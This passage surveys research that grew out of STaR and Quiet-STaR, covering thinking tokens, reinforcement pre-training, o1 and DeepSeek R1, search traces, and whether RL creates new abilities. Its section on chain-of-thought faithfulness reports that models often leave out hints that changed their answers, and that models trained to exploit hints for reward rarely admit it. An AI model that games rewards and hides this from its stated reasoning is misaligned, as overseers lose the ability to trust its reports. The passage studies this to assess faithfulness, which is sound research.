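Longer thoughts gave larger gains, but they helped much less than ordinary written steps. On a sample of 128 GSM8K questions, the original Mistral scored 40.6% when it wrote out eight solutions to each question and took the majority answer. With hidden thoughts running while it wrote, the score was 47.7%. The difference is nine questions, so chance could account for much of it.

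The gains might have come from extra computation rather than from the content of the thoughts. Goyal and colleagues had tested a similar idea in 2023 with "pause tokens", which contain no words but give a model more computation before it continues. Zelikman and colleagues report that fine-tuning with pause tokens raised accuracy on CommonsenseQA only from 26.9% to 28.8% and lowered it on GSM8K. They conclude that thoughts in language help more. The comparison gives some support to that conclusion, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the words because the starting scores and training procedures differed.

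Quiet-STaR brought little improvement on the average token, because most words in web text are either easy to predict or not the kind that reasoning would help with. The gains were concentrated on a small fraction of difficult tokens, such as the name of a theorem or the start of the next step in a proof. This roughly fits the locality study, since the model has to recall something there that the nearby text doesn't contain.

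In several runs, accuracy on the benchmarks rose and later fell. The researchers suspected that the role of the thoughts drifted because training did not tie them to those tasks. They tried only one model size and did not train a model from scratch. The method also has no way to determine when a thought would help, so it uses as much computation to predict the ending of "running" as to predict a step in a proof.

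Huang, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *Fast Quiet-STaR*, measured the cost. After a 256-token prompt, the original Mistral took 3.2 seconds to write 128 tokens, and a version with 16-token thoughts took 52.7 seconds. They reduced the cost by training with long thoughts first and then shortening them in stages, from 16 tokens to 12 to 8. Finally, they trained a model to predict as well without thoughts as the previous one did with them. On Mistral, average accuracy over four tests was as follows:

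| Version | Average accuracy | Delay before first token |
|---|---|---|
| Original Mistral 7B | 32.0% | 0.028 s |
| Quiet-STaR, 16-token thoughts | 39.2% | 0.738 s |
| Fast Quiet-STaR, 8-token thoughts | 41.7% | 0.305 s |
| Fast Quiet-STaR, no thoughts | 41.0% | 0.028 s |

The result in the last row resembles the amortized inference that the lab had studied ten years earlier, in which work on past problems reduces the effort needed to answer later ones. It also suggests that much of the benefit comes from how training changes the model, and that the thoughts need not be present when the model answers. But the staged versions received additional training, which may explain part of their lead over Quiet-STaR. On a second model, Qwen2.5 7B, the version without thoughts averaged 54.4%, compared with 48.7% for the original model and 57.5% for Quiet-STaR with 16-token thoughts.

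### Reinforcement learning during pretraining

Developers usually train a language model in two phases. In pretraining, the model learns to predict a huge amount of text, and in post-training, it learns to follow instructions and solve problems. Reinforcement learning is normally part of post-training. Quiet-STaR offered a way to apply it to the kind of text used in pretraining, and several groups pursued this idea in 2025 and 2026. *Diversity or Precision?* (2025) places Quiet-STaR in the same line of research as Reinforcement Pre-Training, the best known of the later methods.

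In *Reinforcement Pre-Training* (Dong, Dong and colleagues, 2025), the model writes a long chain of thought and then predicts the next token. The reward is 1 if the prediction matches the text and 0 otherwise. On the hardest tokens in a set of mathematics texts, the trained model reached 23.8% accuracy, compared with 20.4% for ordinary prediction. Before this training, the same model scored only 1.4% when it reasoned first, so it had to learn to reason about the next token. On MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, its score rose from 68.9% to 71.1%.

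Despite the name, Dong and colleagues started from a model that had already learned to reason from the outputs of DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, rather than from a newly pretrained one. They trained it on 4,428 competition mathematics problems with solutions. The reward is also open to objection because, as *From $P(y|x)$ to $P(y)$* (2026) points out, text can continue in many valid ways, so a wrong guess need not reflect bad reasoning. After "we can go over some", both "examples" and "steps" are sensible, but only the word that appears in the text earns the reward. Quiet-STaR's reward is more forgiving because a thought gets credit for making the true word more likely, even if another word remains the most likely.

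*RLP* (Hatamizadeh, Akter and colleagues, 2025) uses a graded reward of this kind. It compares the probability of the next token after a thought with the probability from a slightly older copy of the model that doesn't think. If a thought raises the probability from 0.20 to 0.30, the reward is again 0.41. The training step then subtracts the average reward of all thoughts sampled at the same point. The probability without a thought is the same for all of them, so it cancels out, and each thought is in effect compared with the average thought, much as in Quiet-STaR. A thought that is worse than none can therefore still become more probable if the other thoughts are worse.

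The thoughts were also far longer than Quiet-STaR's. In experiments on Qwen3-1.7B, average accuracy was 11.5% when the limit was 64 tokens and 42.2% when it was 2,048. The main results, averaged over tests of mathematics and science, were:

| Model | Before post-training, without RLP | Before post-training, with RLP | After post-training, without RLP | After post-training, with RLP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
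| Qwen3-1.7B | 30.3% | 36.0% | 39.3% | 42.5% |
| Nemotron-Nano-12B | 42.8% | 61.3% | 65.3% | 68.1% |

The table supports the claim that some of the gain survives post-training, which is weaker than Hatamizadeh and colleagues' claim that the gains "compound". On the larger model, the lead shrank from 18.5 points to 2.8 after post-training, and the model with RLP finished slightly behind on the science tests scored by repeated sampling (64.8% against 66.9%). Extra computation doesn't seem to explain the result on the small model, where RLP did better than ordinary training that used the same computation on 35 times as much text (43.4% against 38.0%). It also beat Reinforcement Pre-Training, by 42.9% to 35.7%, when both used the same computation and the same number of rewarded tokens.

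Tan, Lanchantin and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improving Training & Thinking*, had a large model insert thoughts into ordinary documents. They trained Llama-3-8B to imitate the thoughts, then used reinforcement learning to reward thoughts that led to what the large model judged a good continuation. After post-training, the average score on five reasoning tests was 38%, compared with 12% for post-training alone and 16% when the extra training used plain text. Imitation accounted for most of the gain, since the score was 35% without the reinforcement learning on documents. The study is therefore weaker evidence that a model could learn to reason from text without a better reasoner to copy, which was the original hope behind Quiet-STaR.

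### Whether thoughts are explanations

In Quiet-STaR, a thought is a step in a computation, and its value depends only on whether it improves prediction. Goodman and his co-authors did not train the model to keep its thoughts readable, but they expected the thoughts to be partly understandable because a model trained on human language writes them. Some thoughts were understandable. In one, on a page about magnesium nitride, the model began to write the equation for magnesium reacting with nitrogen, which helped it predict that the next words would be about heating the metal. Other thoughts were little more than rough guesses at the next few words.

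Zelikman and colleagues warned that it is impossible to know whether the written reasoning is faithful, meaning that it accurately represents the model's internal processing. They added that there are no safeguards against harmful or biased reasoning if it is useful to the model, and that it is unclear what the rationales should be used for beyond improving prediction.

Researchers have since tested faithfulness in reasoning models by adding a hint to a question. If the hint changes the model's answer, a faithful rationale should mention it. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) tested 12 open-weight models on 498 multiple-choice questions with six kinds of hint. When a hint changed the answer, the rate at which the reasoning acknowledged it ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Training method predicted this rate better than model size did. Young cites earlier work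 by Chen and colleagues that found rates of 25% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1.

In these tests, a model writes its rationale with the answer in view, as STaR's rationalization had models do on purpose. This is a reasonable way to get training examples, but the rationale doesn't record how the model found the answer. Outcome rewards don't correct the problem, because they don't depend on the rationale. Young reports that Chen and colleagues found that when reinforcement learning taught models to exploit hints for reward, the models mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time.

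The exact rates should be treated with caution, because three ways of classifying the same 10,276 responses in Young's data gave overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart. A keyword search found acknowledgments in about 87.5% of the hidden reasoning but only 28.6% of the final answers, so a user who reads only the answer would miss most of them. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that a rationale can be faithful without mentioning the hint. Its experiments used instruction-following models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, so they don't establish this for large reasoning models. But a rationale can leave out one influence and still contain steps that the answer depends on, and a test that only looks for the hint can't detect that dependence.

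## Reasoning models and the comparison with STaR, 2024–2026

In July 2024 Reuters reported that OpenAI was working on a new reasoning technology code-named Strawberry, formerly known as Q*. The report drew on an internal document and people who knew about the project, one of whom said Strawberry had similarities to STaR. Goodman told Reuters that STaR could in theory take language models beyond human-level intelligence, a prospect he called "both exciting and terrifying."

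Goodman had no connection with OpenAI and didn't know the project, so his remark is about where self-teaching might lead and isn't evidence about Strawberry. The link between Strawberry and STaR rests on one anonymous source's comparison. The document described what Strawberry was supposed to do, such as planning ahead and doing research on the web, but not how it worked. A source also said it involved a special form of post-training, which is consistent with STaR but also with most other ways of improving a pretrained model.

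OpenAI released o1 that September, and Axios' *OpenAI releases "Strawberry" model with better reasoning* (2024) identified it as the model code-named Strawberry. Goodman gave his MIT talk less than three weeks later. His host, Joshua Tenenbaum, said there was good reason to think OpenAI had been scaling up ideas closely related to Goodman's, but he added that nobody quite knew what was going on.

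Goodman came closest to claiming a link between STaR and reasoning models when someone asked whether a model that learns to reason on one task gets better at others. He replied that he had about eight GPUs, while friends in San Francisco had, he joked, something like six million. He said they had "tried this" and that it did seem to generalize. By "this" he may have meant STaR or simply training a model on its own reasoning. His lab's own evidence of generalization across tasks was weak.

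### What OpenAI and DeepSeek disclosed

According to *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), OpenAI trained o1 with large-scale reinforcement learning to use its chain of thought productively. Accuracy rose with both more training and more time to think. On the 2024 AIME, a difficult exam for American high-school students, o1 averaged 74% with one attempt per problem, compared with 12% for GPT-4o. It reached 93% when a learned scoring function ranked 1,000 attempts, similar to V-STaR's use of a verifier.

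The announcement doesn't mention STaR or identify the algorithm, what earned a reward, or where the first long rationales came from. OpenAI also hid o1's raw chain of thought from users, giving competitive advantage as one of its reasons.

The Chinese company DeepSeek published far more about R1 in January 2025. It first trained an experimental version, R1-Zero, by reinforcement learning alone. The model wrote several attempts at each problem, and a program rewarded right answers and the correct format. During training, its accuracy on the 2024 AIME rose from 15.6% to 71.0%, and its rationales grew much longer.

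R1-Zero's training used GRPO, which subtracts the average reward and then divides by the standard deviation:

A_i = (r_i − mean of r) / (standard deviation of r)

If one attempt in four is right, it scores +1.73 and each wrong one scores −0.58, whereas STaR gives wrong attempts no weight.

| | STaR | o1 | R1-Zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writer of the rationales | The model | The model | The model |
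| Reward | Right answer | Not disclosed | Right answer and format |
| Wrong attempts | Discarded, or retried with a hint | Not disclosed | Made less probable |
| Updates | In rounds, each from the original model | Not disclosed | Continuous |
| Size | 6 billion parameters | Not disclosed | 671 billion parameters |

R1-Zero's rationales were hard to read and mixed languages, so DeepSeek trained R1 in several stages. One stage is very close to STaR. A partly trained model wrote many solutions, the researchers kept about 600,000 that were correct and readable, and they fine-tuned the original base model on these together with other data. They then trained the resulting model with more reinforcement learning.

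Even this doesn't establish that R1 descends from STaR. Filtering a model's attempts by their answers is an obvious idea for anyone with an answer key, and STaR borrowed from expert iteration. The documented overlap with o1 is even smaller, consisting only of a model learning to improve its own chain of thought through reinforcement learning.

Goodman's group has not claimed that STaR already did what these models do. In *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners* (2025), Gandhi, Chakravarthy, Goodman and colleagues list STaR among the early "off-policy and batch methods". They write that older methods levelled off after a few rounds without finding many effective ways to use extra thinking time, and call DeepSeek-R1 a notable breakthrough.

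### The reasoning that textbooks leave out

Xiang, Snell and colleagues (2025) tried to explain what o1 does that earlier models didn't in *Towards System 2 Reasoning in LLMs*. Their co-authors included Kanishk Gandhi and Jan-Philipp Fränken, who often publish with Goodman. The paper starts from the premise that a published solution to a hard problem rarely shows how anyone found it.

Their example is the "windmill" problem from the 2011 International Mathematical Olympiad. A line turns about one point in a finite set until it hits another point, which becomes the new pivot, and this repeats forever. Contestants had to show that some starting line will use every point as a pivot infinitely often. The solution takes a few sentences and no advanced knowledge. It starts with a line that splits the points roughly in half, but the reason for this choice only becomes clear later. Only a handful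 of the more than 600 contestants solved it. Most tried standard tools that led nowhere, while those who succeeded experimented with drawings and small cases. The published proof includes none of these attempts, so a model trained on it gets no examples of how people searched for the solution.

Xiang and colleagues write the process as

q → z₁ → … → z_K → (s₁, …, s_n, a)

where q is the question, s₁ to s_n are the steps of the written solution and a is the answer. The z's are the thoughts that came first, including the failed ones. They call this sequence the **meta chain of thought**. Ordinary chain of thought covers only the s's, and in a hard problem the first step may make sense only to someone who already knows the whole solution.

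In this scheme, STaR is the starting point for teaching a model to produce such thoughts. Xiang and colleagues propose an extension, Meta-STaR, that would train the model on the search as well as the written steps.

"Towards System 2 Reasoning in LLMs: Learning How to Think With Meta Chain-of ..." argues that o1 already carries out a meta chain of thought. On a set of competition problems, o1's lead over most other models grew with difficulty. The other models wrote solutions about as long as human ones, which suggests that they were imitating finished solutions. These results are reasonable evidence that o1 searches as it writes, but weak evidence about how OpenAI trained it, because different kinds of training could produce the same behavior.

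### Stream of Search

Goodman's group had been working on this gap before o1 came out. People playing the game of 24 try something, notice when it fails and back up, but language models rarely did this. Goodman described three possible reasons: a sequence of words can't represent a search, the transformer (the standard design for language models) can't easily backtrack, or the training data contain few examples of backtracking. He dismissed the first because any search program can print out its steps. He thought the third was likely because people post answers online and leave out their false starts.

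Gandhi, Lee and colleagues (2024) tested the third explanation with Countdown in *Stream of Search (SoS)*. They wrote programs that solved puzzles by classical methods, such as following one line of play to its end before trying another. They devised a simple notation for the current numbers, the goal and each decision to go back. They trained one model from scratch on full searches in this notation, including dead ends. They trained another only on the shortest route to each solution. Both models trained on the same number of tokens, so the second model's training data covered more puzzles.

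In *Reasoning Beyond Limits*, Ferrag, Tihanyi and Debbah (2025) report that the dataset held 500,000 searches, only 57% of which reached a solution. Even so, the model trained on searches was about 25 percentage points more accurate on new puzzles. It wrote valid searches that didn't closely match any one of the programs, though it solved no more puzzles than they did.

The group then used STaR to train this model on its own successful searches. They also tried APA, a reinforcement learning method that updates the model continuously. After training, the models solved 36% of the puzzles they had previously failed to solve, including some that none of the programs could solve. Goodman called the overall gain small but satisfying. APA did about as well as STaR, and both levelled off. Continuous updating is one of the clearest differences between STaR and R1-Zero, but it had little effect in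 this experiment.

### Four habits

A year later, Gandhi and colleagues asked why some models gain much more from reinforcement learning than others. They used Countdown again because it needs little mathematical knowledge. For example, one way to reach a target of 32 from 25, 30, 3 and 4 is (30 − 25 + 3) × 4.

They trained two small open models, Qwen-2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B, identically, for 250 steps of reinforcement learning with four attempts per puzzle. Both started with low scores. Around step 30, Qwen began to write much longer answers and get more of them right. It finished at about 60%, and Llama at about 30%.

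The researchers looked for four behaviors in what the models wrote:

- **Verification:** checking a result along the way.
- **Backtracking:** giving up on an approach that isn't working.
- **Subgoal setting:** breaking the problem into smaller ones.
- **Backward chaining:** working from the target toward the given numbers.

Qwen showed all four behaviors more often than Llama before any reinforcement learning. Size alone didn't close the gap, since Llama-3.1-70B still rarely backtracked. To test whether the behaviors caused the improvement, the researchers fine-tuned Llama on a small set of examples before repeating the reinforcement learning. Some examples were worked attempts at Countdown that showed chosen behaviors, written by Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a stronger model. Others had an empty rationale, or one filled with placeholder tokens to match the length of Claude's.

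| Llama's preparation | Result after reinforcement learning |
|---|---|
| None | About 30% |
| Attempts showing all four behaviors | Similar to Qwen or better |
| Attempts showing the behaviors, all with wrong answers | Same as with correct attempts |
| Empty or placeholder rationales | About 30–35% |

The third row is surprising because STaR is based on the assumption that a right answer is a sign of useful reasoning. Here, attempts that all ended in wrong answers prepared the model just as well. Right answers still mattered in the reinforcement learning that followed, which rewarded only success. The result suggests that the early examples mattered because they taught a way of working, which the reward could then refine.

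When the examples showed all four behaviors, reinforcement learning made backtracking and verification more common, while subgoal setting and backward chaining declined. Either of those two survived when the examples paired it with backtracking alone. Late in training, Qwen also stopped writing remarks such as "8*35 is 280 which is too high" and simply tried one combination after another. Counting explicit checks can therefore underestimate how much checking a model does.

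Examples built around Countdown might have taught Llama something specific to the puzzle, so the researchers also used mathematical web pages. Backtracking and verification were rare in a sample of 200,000 documents from two collections. The researchers used a larger Qwen model to select pages that showed the four behaviors and pages that hardly did, then to rewrite both groups as questions, thoughts and answers. They trained two versions of Llama further, each on 8.3 million tokens from one group. After reinforcement learning, the version trained on the behaviors did about as well as Qwen-2.5-3B, while the other improved little.

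This is good evidence of cause and effect, especially since both sets of pages were rewritten the same way, but it is narrower than the title suggests. All the reinforcement learning was on one puzzle, which people solve by trying combinations, so backtracking is bound to help. Stronger models also wrote the examples and rewrote the pages, so Llama did not acquire these habits by teaching itself.

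### People thinking aloud

The four behaviors came from ideas about how skilled people solve problems. Goodman said at MIT that the lab was also recording people thinking aloud as they played the game of 24 and similar games. Allen Newell and Herbert Simon had used this method in early research on problem solving, but psychologists later used it less, partly because transcribing and coding the recordings took so much work.

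In 2025 Goodman and five co-authors published *Scaling up the think-aloud method*, which used recordings of 640 people thinking aloud as they played the game of 24. Software transcribed the speech and turned each transcript into a map of the moves the player considered. The software agreed moderately well with human coders. These maps have much the same form as the searches in Stream of Search, so researchers can compare people and models move by move, as Goodman's comparison of birds and aeroplanes would require.

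### New ability or better use of old ability

Gandhi and colleagues write that reinforcement learning can only amplify behaviors that appear in successful attempts. If so, a model trained this way might only get better at things it could already do.

In April 2025, Yang Yue and colleagues at Tsinghua University argued for roughly this view. They gave models many attempts at each problem and counted it as solved if any attempt was right, a measure known as pass@k for k attempts. If a model has a chance p of success on each attempt, then

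pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

Yue and colleagues found that trained models did better than their base models with a few attempts at each problem, but the base models overtook them with many. They concluded that training had made the models more efficient at finding solutions already within their reach, and had narrowed the range of problems they could solve. A hypothetical test with two problems shows how both effects can occur together. If a base model has a 2% chance of solving each problem on each attempt, it scores 2% with one attempt and 99% with 256. If training raises its chance to 90% on one problem and lowers it to zero on the other, the trained model scores 45% with one attempt and 50% with 256.

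One objection is that pass@k counts lucky guesses. Every AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so random guessing would find the right one within 256 attempts about 23% of the time. When Xumeng Wen and colleagues counted an attempt only if its reasoning was also correct, the trained models kept their lead. The problem of right answers from bad reasoning, which earlier affected the training data, here affects the test.

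Mingjie Liu and colleagues at Nvidia objected that most studies stopped training too early. They trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters for more than 2,000 steps on a wide range of tasks. The trained model solved some problems that the base model failed to solve no matter how many attempts it had.

Part of the disagreement is over what counts as a new ability. Suppose a problem takes ten steps and the base model gets each one right 20% of the time. It will complete all ten about once in ten million attempts. If training on shorter problems raises the figure to 95% per step, the model will succeed about 60% of the time. The base model could already do each step, but nobody would ever have seen it produce the whole solution. For practical purposes that is a new ability, even though training only strengthened abilities the model already had. GPT-J's progress from two-digit to five-digit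 sums under STaR was of this kind.

The process still needs some successes to start from. Goodman suggested, in what he called speculation, that self-taught models level off because they explore too little on their own, and that improving further would take more aggressive exploration during training. The simulation of Rationale-Guided Policy Optimization is consistent with this, since its model needed outside help to get its first successes.

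### Where the authors went

Goodman has also worked at Google DeepMind since 2024, as a research scientist on AI safety and the post-training of language models, according to LawZero. He later co-founded humans& with Eric Zelikman, the lead author of STaR and Quiet-STaR, who is its chief executive. The company's other founders include Georges Harik, an early Google employee who worked on Quiet-STaR. Felicis, an investor, describes the company as "rooted in human connection".

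In October 2026 humans& introduced a model called Ampersand. Its published results, like those of STaR-GATE, concern simulated users, so they don't yet show how well the model works with people.
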